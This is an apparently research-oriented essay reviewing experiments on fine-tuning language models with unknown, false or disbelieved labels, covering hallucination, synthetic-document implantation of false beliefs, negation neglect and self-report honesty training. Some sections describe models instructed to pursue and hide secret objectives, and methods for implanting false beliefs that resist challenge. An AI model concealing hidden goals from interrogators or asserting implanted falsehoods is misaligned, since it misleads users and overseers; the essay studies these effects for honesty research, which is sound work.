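Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They trained one model on each of two datasets. In both, the labels on familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The labels on unfamiliar questions were also evenly spread in the first dataset, but were half B and half C in the second. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C. The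 second model had learned which letters were common in the answer key for unfamiliar questions, whatever their subject. This is a small version of "predict the answer key", but the model seems to rely on it only where it has nothing better to go on.

The same thing happens when the label is "I don't know". Kang and colleagues compared three training sets on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. The first gave the correct answer to every question, and the model trained on it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The second labeled unfamiliar questions "I don't know" instead, and its model gave that response more often as questions became less familiar. The third assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, and its model used the phrase about equally often regardless of how familiar the question was. The difference between the last two models therefore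 came from which questions had the label. To learn this pattern, the second model must also have had some internal signal of what it didn't know, which fits evidence from probes.

Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on a training set that was half Unknown. After 50 epochs, the model trained with ordinary labels answered every test question and got 38.8% right. The model trained on the relabelled data answered 55.6% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Over the whole test set, wrong answers fell from 61% to 21%, but right answers also fell, from 39% to 34%, because the model withheld some answers it would have got right.

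Rewards can have a similar effect to labels. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, giving +2 for a correct choice and −3 for a wrong one. A blind guess among four options then averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but abstained when it scored 0.

### When a whole kind of fact is new

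It is hard to know which real facts a model has already seen. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, avoided this problem by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They first continued pre-training Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of these people. They then used half of those 2,000 as the source of known facts for fine-tuning and the other half for test questions. The remaining 1,000 people were new to the model.

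The baseline model learned to answer questions from known facts about all four attributes. Dang and colleagues then replaced every fact about one attribute, such as the majors, with facts about the unknown people. After three epochs, accuracy on test questions about that attribute fell by more than half. It also fell on real questions from EntityQuestions and, to a lesser extent, on the other three attributes, for which the training set still contained known facts.

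The share of unknown facts among facts of the same kind mattered more than their number. Dang and colleagues found slight damage when a small share of the facts about majors were unknown, but severe damage when they kept those unknown facts and deleted the known ones about majors. This may help explain why Unknown facts seemed harmless at the best stopping point in the 2024 experiment, where each mixed training set had known examples of every relation. In that experiment, the model trained on the one set with no known facts already performed worst at that point.

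Dang and colleagues trace the errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when producing the next one. As the share of unknown facts rose, the model attended less to the person's name when answering, and its accuracy fell. That would make sense if the model were learning to guess blindly, because while it knows nothing about the people in the training set, their names don't help it predict the labels.

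Their two interventions give this explanation mixed support. A penalty on changes to the output of the attention layers reduced errors, including on the real questions. But on those questions, attention to the names fell further with the penalty than without it, so a loss of attention to names cannot be the whole cause. The other intervention, which they call KnownPatch, saved the known facts for the end of training. With 20% known facts at the end, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts. Even with 5%, it was much higher than when they shuffled the same examples together.

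They also looked at how the errors spread from one task to another. They trained the model to reason about unknown people and then tested variants of the task that differed in wording, meaning or both:

| Test task, compared with the training task | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Same task | 25.6 |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8 |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 16.6 |
| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7 |
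| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9 |

Wording mattered far more than meaning. If the model had learned a new rule about what to report, that rule should apply however a question is phrased, so most of this damage looks more superficial. The remaining 5.9 points could still reflect something general.

### Overfitting, forgetting or a habit of guessing

All of these studies find more errors after training on unknown facts, which could have at least three causes. The model may overfit, learning its training examples so closely that it does worse on others. Learning new facts may make it forget old ones. Or it may learn a habit of giving answers that are not based on anything it knows.

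General overfitting is the easiest explanation to rule out. It should hurt any model that trains for 50 epochs, but the models trained on HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown facts lost at most half a point. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained the smallest Qwen model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the Unknown facts. When they left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

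A habit of guessing could explain this decline only if it stopped the models from using knowledge they had. Learning to answer instead of admitting ignorance would not be enough, because the models already answered every question, and the ones that went wrong were questions whose answers they had known. Gekhman and colleagues leaned towards the stronger habit as the explanation because the errors spread to unrelated relations, but they acknowledge that they did not distinguish it from forgetting.

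Kaplan and colleagues tried to separate the effects of a general habit of answering without knowledge from those of forgetting through interference. They taught the model the countries of invented places, some with city-like names such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena) and others with random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A general habit should develop equally in both cases, since the model knows nothing about any of these places. Interference should be worse with the city-like names, because the model represents them much as it represents real cities. After training on a million facts of each kind, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with city-like names and by no more than 4 with identifiers. In a run with 10,000 facts, names that mixed the two styles caused intermediate losses, which were larger the more similar the names were to real cities.

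Their explanation treats the model as a store that links a vector k for each subject to a vector u for its answer. When training links a new subject to answer a, the score of any answer y for a stored subject s changes by

η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_s⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets are inner products. These are larger for vectors that point in similar directions. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of Greece as Milan's location, to the extent that the model represents Milan and Bergadena alike. The model forgets where Milan is once the score of Greece overtakes that of Italy. On this account, the typical disturbance to a stored fact grows with the square root of the number of new facts, so ten times as many facts of the same kind would disturb it about 3.2 times as much.

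The formula correctly predicts the order of the results but not their size. The random identifiers had an average cosine similarity to real cities of 0.45, compared with 0.71 for the city-like names. The ratio of the squares of these numbers is 0.4, so the formula predicts that a million identifiers would do about as much damage as 400,000 city-like names. They actually did less damage than the 10,000 names in the smaller run, which lowered performance by about 10 points. Kaplan and colleagues intend the account only to predict orderings.

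The experiment also does less to rule out a guessing habit than the paper suggests. A model could learn to answer carelessly about things called "Loc_" followed by a string of characters without doing the same for Milan. Stronger evidence comes from the paper's remedy, self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. With this penalty the model still learned 93% of the Unknown facts, but accuracy on the other HighlyKnown facts ended at 91%, compared with 78% without it. The model had just as much practice at stating things it had not known in both cases, so that practice alone cannot have caused the errors.

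Fine-tuning may have made the model worse at retrieving facts rather than making it forget them. KnownPatch restored accuracy on people who did not appear in the fine-tuning data, and it helped even with attributes that the final examples did not cover. Those examples could not have retaught the facts, so most of them must still have been in the model.

There is separate evidence that models also learn to guess, but it comes from questions they cannot answer. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on general instruction data and varied what share of the factual claims in the answers the model already knew. Every version of the training set included the same 302 refusals to prompts that the model knew too little to answer. They then asked for biographies of 500 people. The model refused 214 times when it had known all the claims in its training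 data, 13 times when it had known half, and 4 times when it had known none. Kang and colleagues' hypothesis would explain this. In the first version, the only training examples that went beyond the model's knowledge were refusals, while the others also included many confident answers that the model could not have given itself. The answers were somewhat shorter in the versions with fewer known claims, which might account for some of the difference.

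Learning unknown facts therefore seems to interfere with the recall of known ones, and seeing confident answers to unfamiliar questions seems to teach a model to guess. The interference is probably small in ordinary fine-tuning. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on 15,000 general instruction examples, accuracy on well-known facts ended only 2.6 points below where it started. The guessing is more relevant to honesty, but none of these experiments shows a model asserting the opposite of what it believes.

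### Ignorance and steady wrong belief

The Unknown grade does not separate ignorance from steady wrong belief, and neither does the rule Yang and colleagues use to decide what a model knows. When asked where Benedict is, PaLM 2-S suggested Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, so it evidently did not know (the answer was Hubbard County). But a model that consistently believes Sydney is Australia's capital could get the same grade on that question.

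A fact may even be more likely to be graded Unknown when the model holds a steady wrong belief than when it is guessing. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which reduces the Sydney model's 0.05 for Canberra to about 0.003. That model then has a 61% chance of never answering Canberra in 160 samples, which would make the fact Unknown. A model that guesses evenly among twenty cities keeps Canberra at 0.05 and will almost certainly answer Canberra at least once, so the fact would count as WeaklyKnown or better. Ignorance leads to the Unknown grade mainly when the model gives the right answer little or no probability.

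Kang and colleagues' measure of unfamiliarity on MMLU has a similar problem. They score a question as more unfamiliar when the pre-trained model gives the right option a lower probability. A model that was guessing at random would give it 25%, so the questions scored as most unfamiliar are those on which the model prefers a wrong answer.

A model can hardly have firm beliefs about invented people and places, so the studies that use them isolate the effect of ignorance. They show that training on unknown facts can do harm even when the labels contradict nothing the model believes, but they don't test whether contradiction makes the harm worse. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Learning or Self-aligning?*. They collected multiple-choice questions that a model got wrong and trained it either on the correct answers or on its own wrong ones. Across four models, four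 subjects and three kinds of test, the model trained on its own wrong answers did better in 45 of 48 comparisons. For example, LLaMA-2-13B trained on history questions scored 49% on other subjects when the labels were its own wrong answers and 38% when they were the correct ones. So correct labels that differ from the model's answers can do more damage than false labels that match them. However, a model has to pick something on a multiple-choice question, so many of those wrong answers may have been guesses rather than beliefs.

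A few researchers distinguish conflict from ignorance. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that about 15% of training examples remained unlearned after fine-tuning, and they list missing knowledge and conflict with earlier knowledge as separate causes. Their finding concerns which labels a model fails to learn, not how the labels it does learn affect its other answers. They also test for missing knowledge by checking whether the model repeatedly fails to produce the right answer, and that test on its own would count the Sydney model as missing knowledge.

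*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes a more useful distinction. It uses entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, to identify "confident conflicts", where the model is sure of the next token but the label is a different one. The Sydney model and the model that guesses among twenty cities have the same loss on Canberra, but the first has an entropy of about 0.6 bits (if Melbourne gets the remaining 0.05) and the second has 4.3 bits. The paper calls confident conflicts a primary source of forgetting, and the formula from Kaplan and colleagues suggests one possible reason. For the Sydney model, ū is close to the vector for Sydney, so training pushes that one answer down hard for every similar subject, whereas for the guessing model it pushes twenty answers down a little. But confident conflicts often involve noise in the data as well as specific names, so they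 include false labels and differences in phrasing along with correct facts that the model disbelieves.

The Unknown grade could be split without a new experiment. Gekhman and colleagues collected 170 answers to each question, which would show whether the model kept giving the same wrong answer or a different one each time, but they do not report this. Becker and colleagues have published their base models' answers, each marked as supporting, contradicting or unrelated to the claim in the training data. They sampled only two answers to each of five questions per claim. That is few for establishing a steady belief, but it would be enough for a first comparison between labels that contradict what the model believes and labels that are merely new to it.

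## Whether fine-tuning against a belief changes the belief

If training has convinced a model that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the model is honest when it says so. The worry that training a model on answers it disbelieves will teach it to assert things against its beliefs therefore depends on whether fine-tuning can change those beliefs.

Most experiments on this question use false claims, because researchers can then be surer that the training data conflicts with the model's beliefs. Any capable model has been trained on many texts that say cakes bake at about 350°F, so a text that puts the temperature at 450°F contradicts its belief. These experiments can show whether training can overturn a belief, even though the model in them starts out right and the training data is wrong.

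### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of machine-written documents in which a claim is presented as true. It imitates pre-training, where the same fact appears in many different texts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time.

The researchers begin by writing a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It gives background, supporting reasons and consequences, and settles awkward details, such as whether a year on Earth would still last as long if gravity followed an inverse cube law. Another language model then lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It proposes specific documents of each type, then writes, criticises and revises them. This produces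 about 40,000 documents of around 500 tokens each, at a cost of roughly $80 per claim.

Next, the researchers put a tag at the start of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They train the model on all of this text with the pre-training loss, which they compute on everything except the tag. In effect, the tag is the prompt and the whole document is the label. Without the tag and the web pages, models tend to bring up the claim where it isn't relevant. A model with a false belief about the approval of a drug for ALS, a nerve disease, might mention the drug to someone who wants advice on a career in healthcare policy.

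The claims fall into four groups:

| Group | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
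| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

Claims about events after the cutoff resemble unknown labels, because the model has learned nothing that contradicts them. The other groups are much closer to false, disbelieved labels.

### Testing how deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pre-training. They examine whether the model uses the claim when reasoning about distantly related questions, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

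The tests of distant reasoning used tasks in which the claim mattered but the prompt did not mention it. The model trained on 450°F had to write code for a smart oven, explain a commercial bakery's safety rules, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth better. Except on egregious claims, the trained models mostly answered in line with the falsehood. Some effects reached distant topics that an isolated answer would not affect. For example, belief in the inverse cube law changed estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

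In one challenge, the prompt began "You were just finetuned on something false" and instructed the model to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 spent four turns pointing out contradictions. Most of the implanted beliefs survived, and the models often tried to change Claude's view. Models that had only read the claim in their prompt gave it up far more easily. Longer reasoning made no consistent difference, at least up to about 1,200 tokens. But the beliefs were not always coherent. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

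For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted claims. The probe mostly classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, again except for egregious claims. This is some evidence against the view that fine-tuning changes what a model does but not what it believes. If the model had said 450°F while still representing 350°F as correct, the probe should have classified 450°F as false and 350°F as true.

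They also trained a stricter probe to pick out implanted falsehoods, using a smaller model that had learned 20 false claims and 20 true ones. It identified most of the falsehoods and missed only the most plausible ones, which were all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. But a probe can succeed at this without detecting disbelief. For instance, the synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow fine-tuning biases a model's activations strongly enough to reveal what the training was about.

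It is harder to rule out that the model is only pretending. In a separate experiment, Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on four simpler tests of belief when told to pretend that honey spoils quickly. It still scored 100% or nearly so when the prompt also warned about false training or stated the true fact. *Believe It or Not* reports a similar check in which the pretending model did well on direct questions but poorly when it had to scrutinise its own reasoning, whereas the fine-tuned model kept to its answers. That is some evidence that fine-tuning does more than teach a model to pretend, but the two experiments disagree, so I am reluctant to rely on the behavioural tests alone. The probe results matter more here, because a model that predicts the answer key could also pass many of the behavioural tests.

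### Direct editing, and claims that do not take hold

Direct knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a particular subject. Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, which treats a weight matrix as a store of links between subjects and answers, much as Kaplan and colleagues do in their account of forgetting. To change the best temperature for baking cakes, for example, it replaces the link to 350°F with one to 450°F. Each claim came with a full description, so Slocum and colleagues split the description into single-sentence facts and edited those.

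The edited models did poorly on almost everything. They often picked up one aspect or consequence of a claim without the rest, roughly as the isolated-answer hypothesis predicts. Writing up to 100 versions of each edit did not consistently improve the results. The comparison puts editing at a slight disadvantage, because editing suits simple swaps such as Rome for Paris better than detailed stories. It still shows that a model can learn a new answer without acquiring a coherent new belief.

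Document training also has limits. Egregious claims were the least likely to survive criticism, and how plausible the model found a claim before training best predicted success. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility by the probability the untrained model gave to the false options in multiple-choice questions, which accounted for about 60% of the variation on most tests. More documents helped somewhat. The model typically began to believe a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and its belief in egregious claims was still growing at 40,000.

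### What happens to neighbouring beliefs

One set of probe experiments on two small Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, tested whether implanting a false claim changed related beliefs and left unrelated ones alone. The false claims were bad instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that the results of mathematical expressions depend on geographical location.

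The probe is simple. It takes the average activations for true statements, μ_T, and for false ones, μ_F, and scores a new statement with activations a as

score = σ((μ_T − μ_F) · a)

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A high score means that the model represents the statement much as it represents true ones. For each claim, the experiments scored 20 statements that the claim made more likely, such as that schools had updated their science curricula after the discovery, and the negations of those statements.

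| Claim and model | Claim's score before | Change in the claim | Change in related statements | Change in their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes, 3B | 0.27 | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cakes, 8B | 0.09 | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Planet, 3B | 0.94 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Planet, 8B | 0.85 | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics, 3B | 0.68 | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Mathematics, 8B | 0.40 | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

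In the smaller model, the scores of related statements rose for all three claims, but the scores of unrelated statements changed too. In the larger model (8B), the scores of unrelated statements mostly stayed the same, but those of related statements clearly rose only for the mathematics claim. The 8B model's score for the baking claim rose a great deal while the scores of related statements hardly changed, which looks more like an isolated answer than a revised belief.

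I would treat these numbers with caution because the probe may partly measure how plausible a sentence sounds. Before any training, the 3B model scored 0.94 for the invented planet and 0.68 for mathematics that varies with location, and I doubt it held either view.

The same experiments suggest that training on false claims might blur a model's distinction between truth and falsehood more generally. The test used 40 simple statements, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China and that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. In the 8B model, true statements scored 0.88 higher than false ones on average before training. After training on a false claim, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78, almost entirely because true statements scored lower. Training on two collections of ordinary dialogue did not change the gap, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so a change of subject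 or style can have nearly the same effect as training on false claims.

Opinions spread in a similar way. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports training models on liberal and conservative conversations. The resulting political shift was weaker on questions less similar in meaning to the training data, but it still affected a task that measured gender bias.

### Documents that label a claim false

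In the belief-depth experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models came to believe most of the claims in the documents even when added disclaimers stated that the content was false. The disclaimers weakened belief only in the egregious claims.

In 2026, researchers tested much heavier warnings. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and wrote documents reporting them. They then put several sentences before and after each document to explain that the story was fabricated. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-397B on these documents raised the share of its answers that agreed with the claims from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% when the documents had no warnings. The researchers named this effect negation neglect. Repeating the warning immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim did not prevent it.

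The model could understand the warnings. When it read the same documents in its prompt, without training on them, it accepted the claims only 15.3% of the time. Including the true version of events in the documents, in this case that Noah Lyles won, reduced belief after training to 39.9%. Putting the negation inside the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", worked best, reducing belief to 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other.

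The researchers attribute this to inductive bias. A model can learn to predict the documents while still denying the claim, but that solution is unstable, and further training pushes the model towards representing the claim as true. Other qualifications also failed to prevent belief. After training on documents that labelled claims as fiction, or gave them a 3% chance of being true, a smaller Qwen model believed the claims more than 97% of the time.

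This is a problem for the thesis that a model learns whatever motive it attributes to the author. An author who repeatedly says a story is fabricated does not believe it, yet the model learns to assert the story as fact. Slocum and colleagues also found that citing well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all in their documents made no real difference. In document training, the content of a claim seems to matter much more than who appears to be making it or why. The thesis might still hold for short answers in a conversation, where the model has less content to learn from.

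Because of negation neglect, it is much safer to write a correction as "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" than as "Sydney is the capital of Australia. This is a common myth." The second version has the structure that failed in these experiments.

### Damage to unrelated knowledge

Most of these experiments change one belief at a time, but a large fine-tuning set may contradict a model's beliefs hundreds of times. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether contradictory facts do more harm than new ones, a question that the experiments on unknown facts leave open.

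They taught GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, a set of 2,000 facts and then tracked how many it could still recall. After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 new facts that contradicted nothing, it recalled about 93% of them. In the other condition, they taught it the 2,000 facts and 1,000 more, and then trained it on statements contradicting some or all of the additional 1,000. None of the contradictions concerned the original 2,000 facts, but the damage to those was severe:

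| Contradictory facts | Recall of the 2,000 unrelated facts | New answer to the trained statement | New answer to a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 58% |
| 100 | 24% | 100% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 99% | 44% |

Changing only the neurons that earlier training had hardly used did not solve the problem. With 8,000 such neurons and 1,000 contradictions, the model recalled 22% of the unrelated facts and learned 28% of the new answers. With MEMIT, a direct editing method, the model retained 61% of the unrelated facts but learned only 20% of the new answers.

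Contradictory facts took about twice as many passes to learn, so longer training may have caused some of the damage in the table. It cannot explain all of it, because Clemente and colleagues saw the same contrast when they fixed the amount of training and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J also showed the contrast. The interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe may partly explain it.

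Still, I doubt that ten corrections would badly damage a modern model. The models tested were small and old, the beliefs being contradicted came from recent fine-tuning rather than pre-training, and the final round of training contained only contradictions. In an ordinary dataset, most labels match the model's beliefs, so training on them reinforces its existing knowledge. Slocum and colleagues mixed in as many web pages as synthetic documents, and their probes could still recognise genuine knowledge afterwards. The direction of the effect probably does carry over, so training a modern model on facts that contradict its beliefs would still do more damage than training it on new facts.

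Clemente and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could sort statements into familiar, new and contradictory ones. The classifier used a model's activations and gradients (which show how training on a statement would change the model's parameters), and was right 95% of the time for a pre-trained GPT-2. The new statements were about invented people and places, with names such as Sylvan Myrthil, so the task may have been easier than sorting real labels.

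### Bare labels and documents that give reasons

Clemente and colleagues trained their model on single sentences, which are closer to question-and-answer labels than synthetic documents are. With 1,000 contradictions, the model almost always gave the new answer when tested in the trained wording, but less than half the time when tested with a paraphrase. Many of the updates were therefore little more than memorised sentences. A larger model would presumably do better on paraphrases, but it could still fail on questions less closely related to the training sentences.

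Varied training text seems to be what leads a model to use a claim in distantly related reasoning. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the original description. Models trained on the paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse when they had to use the claim in a task or an estimate. The paraphrases included the same reasons and background as the description, so reasons alone were not enough to make models use the claim this way.

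Another experiment in *Believe It or Not* comes closest to comparing labels with documents directly. It replaced the documents with conversations between a user and an assistant. Training only on the assistant's replies, as developers normally do, implanted the claims less well than documents did. Training on the user's messages too removed this difference, perhaps because the model then learns that users also take the claim for granted, and not just that an assistant should say it. However, the replies gave many reasons for the claims. In one example, the assistant explains that 450°F gives a dark crust, makes the cake rise evenly and caramelises the sugar. The experiment therefore compares two formats for giving reasons, and doesn't test the bare label "450°F".

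Document training also uses far more text, with about 20 million tokens of synthetic documents for one claim. An ordinary fine-tuning set might contain the label "Canberra" once, and training might pass over it three times. The success of document training shows that a model's beliefs can change, but not that a one-word label is enough to change them. It may therefore help to teach a fact through documents before training the model to assert it.

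### From false claims to true ones

Training should instill true beliefs more easily than false ones. Slocum and colleagues had to invent a whole world to support each falsehood, while a true claim may already have support from other facts the model has learned. Plausibility also helps. The Sydney model gives Canberra a probability of only 0.05, but Llama presumably gives an inverse cube law of gravity far less.

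True claims can be implausible to a model, however, and plausibility to the model is what counts. For events after the cutoff, Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real news, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and implanted the false claim that it had not happened. The false versions tended to be more plausible to Llama even before training. Training it on the correct label, that the regime fell, would therefore have meant training against its expectations.

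The correct labels that a model disbelieves are truths that pre-training failed to teach it, sometimes because the misconception is more common in the training text or fits better with the model's other beliefs. A model that thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia may also believe that the prime minister works there and that foreign embassies are there. When a belief has that much support, a true label may be little better than a false one at changing it.

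## Honesty training matched to belief or to truth

If a model is trained on a correct answer but keeps its old belief, it may or may not become less honest about other things. The most direct evidence comes from attempts to train models to admit that they gave false answers. In this training, the label is a verdict on the answer the model has just given, such as "No, that was false". Researchers can match the verdict to the facts or to the model's belief, then measure the model's honesty on an unrelated task.

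### Training a model to admit false answers

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) describe self-report fine-tuning in *Spilling the Beans*. They used GPT-4.1 to write 385 high-school questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and turned each question into two short conversations, for 770 in all. In each conversation, the user asks the question, the assistant gives one of the two answers, the user asks whether that answer was true, and the assistant replies truthfully. For example, when asked what the death of cells from injury or disease is called, the assistant says "necrosis" in one conversation and confirms it, and says "apoptosis" in the other and admits that this was false. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a related method that rewards models for confessing.

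Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for three epochs on both of the assistant's replies, so the model learned to give false answers as well as to admit them. On new questions of the same type, it answered falsely 39% of the time, but when given an answer to judge, it judged correctly 96% of the time.

They then tested it on four much longer tasks, of 20 to 150 turns. In each, the model worked for a user while the prompt also gave it a hidden objective and told it to keep that objective secret. Afterwards an interrogator asked the model about its objectives. Nothing in the training data resembled this. The main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of admissions that are correct) with recall (the share of hidden objectives the model admits):

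F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the question that worked best, the trained model scored 0.98 and the untrained model 0. On a similar question, the trained model admitted to a secret objective in 779 of 800 interrogations where it had one and in 43 of 800 where it had none, for an F1 of 0.96. The untrained model admitted to a secret objective in 10 of 800. The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none. Asking the model whether it was doing anything harmful worked less well, with F1 scores of 0.32 and 0.55 on two such questions.

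Some of this may be disobedience rather than honesty, since the model could admit its objective only by breaking an instruction. In a separate test that did not involve lying, the model's compliance with system instructions fell from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues traced the drop to the false answers. A model trained on those answers without the verdicts complied only 29% of the time. The researchers think weaker obedience contributes to the result but probably does not explain most of it.

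### Why the false answers matter

In the 2026 version of the paper, Li and colleagues left the false answers in the conversations but trained only on the verdicts. The resulting model revealed no details on any of the four tasks, and its F1 fell sharply on two.

A likely reason is that untrained GPT-4.1 already gave accurate verdicts on these easy questions about 99% of the time, so training on the verdicts alone could change very little. Training on the first answers alone, half of which were false, reduced the accuracy of the verdicts to 72%, where chance is 50%. The full method therefore pushes the model towards dishonesty through the first answers while training it to be honest in the verdicts, and the honesty seems to generalize rather than the dishonesty.

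The verdicts also have to be consistent. When Li and colleagues reversed a random 10% of them, the transfer to hidden objectives became weaker. Adding an equal amount of ordinary instruction data did no harm and even led the model to reveal more detail. So honesty training seems to tolerate a lot of unrelated data but few contradictory labels. However, this experiment cannot separate the effects of falsehood and disbelief, because the reversed verdicts were both false and contrary to the model's belief.

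The same verdicts had different effects under different prompts. The model revealed nothing on two of the four tasks when the system prompt during training told it to admit factual errors, but revealed more on two of them when the prompt described an assistant that values honesty above all else. This fits the idea that a model learns whatever motive it attributes to the writer, since admissions look like obedience when the prompt asks for them. But a prompt telling the model always to defend its answers had little effect, even though admitting an error against that instruction should look especially honest.

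### Matching the verdict to belief

On easy questions the model believes the correct answer, so a verdict that matches its belief also matches the truth. To separate belief from truth, Li and colleagues used *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. They selected questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer in at least seven.

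They then made two versions of the training data. For the Sydney model, the conversations would have looked like this:

| Assistant's answer | Verdict matched to the truth | Verdict matched to belief |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Yes, that was true | No, that was false |
| Sydney | No, that was false | Yes, that was true |

In the truth-matched version, every verdict is a correct label that the model disbelieves. This is the closest test so far of training a model on correct answers it disbelieves, although the labels concern the model's own answers rather than the subject itself. In the belief-matched version, every verdict is false but matches what the model believes.

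With truth-matched verdicts, most of the transfer disappeared. With belief-matched verdicts, the model recovered much of it, though not all.

For these comparisons, Li and colleagues interrogated every model about the same transcripts, which the untrained GPT-4.1 had produced. On these transcripts, the original self-report model, trained on easy questions, had an F1 of 0.93 and revealed 15%, 90%, 50% and 18% of the details on the four tasks. The untrained model had an F1 of 0.02 and revealed none. The error bars are 95% bootstrapped intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling the results. These intervals can be wide with only 20 hidden-objective transcripts per task, and they reach ±18 percentage points in another comparison that uses the same measure of detail. They also don't include variation between training runs.

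Weaker obedience is a less convincing explanation here than for the main result, because both versions contain the same answers and differ only in the verdicts. The verdicts might affect obedience, since adding them to the original training raised compliance from 29% to 61%, but it isn't obvious why honest falsehoods should make a model less obedient than dishonest truths.

A few of the selected beliefs were probably weaker than they looked, because a model that gives a particular wrong answer only half the time still has a 17% chance of giving it at least seven times in ten tries. That might help explain why belief-matched verdicts did not restore all of the transfer.

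Every verdict in the truth-matched data contradicts the model's belief, so the rule "say the opposite of what you believe" fits the data perfectly. A model could learn that rule without being able to predict the answer key, which removes one of the main obstacles to the likelihood argument. The rule would fit an ordinary fine-tuning set badly, because most labels there agree with the model. If only 3% of the labels contradicted the model, the rule would fail on the other 97%. Asking the truth-matched model for verdicts on easy questions would show whether it had learned to reverse its beliefs.

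The model could instead have changed its beliefs, since the truth-matched verdicts reveal which answer is correct according to the key. If it had quickly accepted those answers, it would have spent the rest of its training giving honest verdicts, and its honesty should have transferred as it did with the easy questions. The loss of transfer suggests this mostly did not happen. The verdicts were a sentence long and gave no reasons, much like the bare labels that are least likely to produce a coherent new belief.

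### Honesty that fails to spread

The experiment can show that training on correct but disbelieved labels does not make the model more honest on these tasks, but it can't show that such training teaches dishonesty. The untrained model almost never admitted to a hidden objective, so its score had almost no room to fall. GPT-4.1 would have scored about zero whether truth-matched training had made it much more deceptive or it had memorised a few hundred exam verdicts and learned nothing about honesty.

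Detecting learned dishonesty requires a test on which the untrained model is honest at least some of the time. Verdicts on easy questions would work, because GPT-4.1 starts at 99%. The hidden-objective tasks would also work with a model that reveals more before training. Claude Sonnet 4 revealed up to 40% of the details, but Li and colleagues could not fine-tune it through Anthropic's interface.

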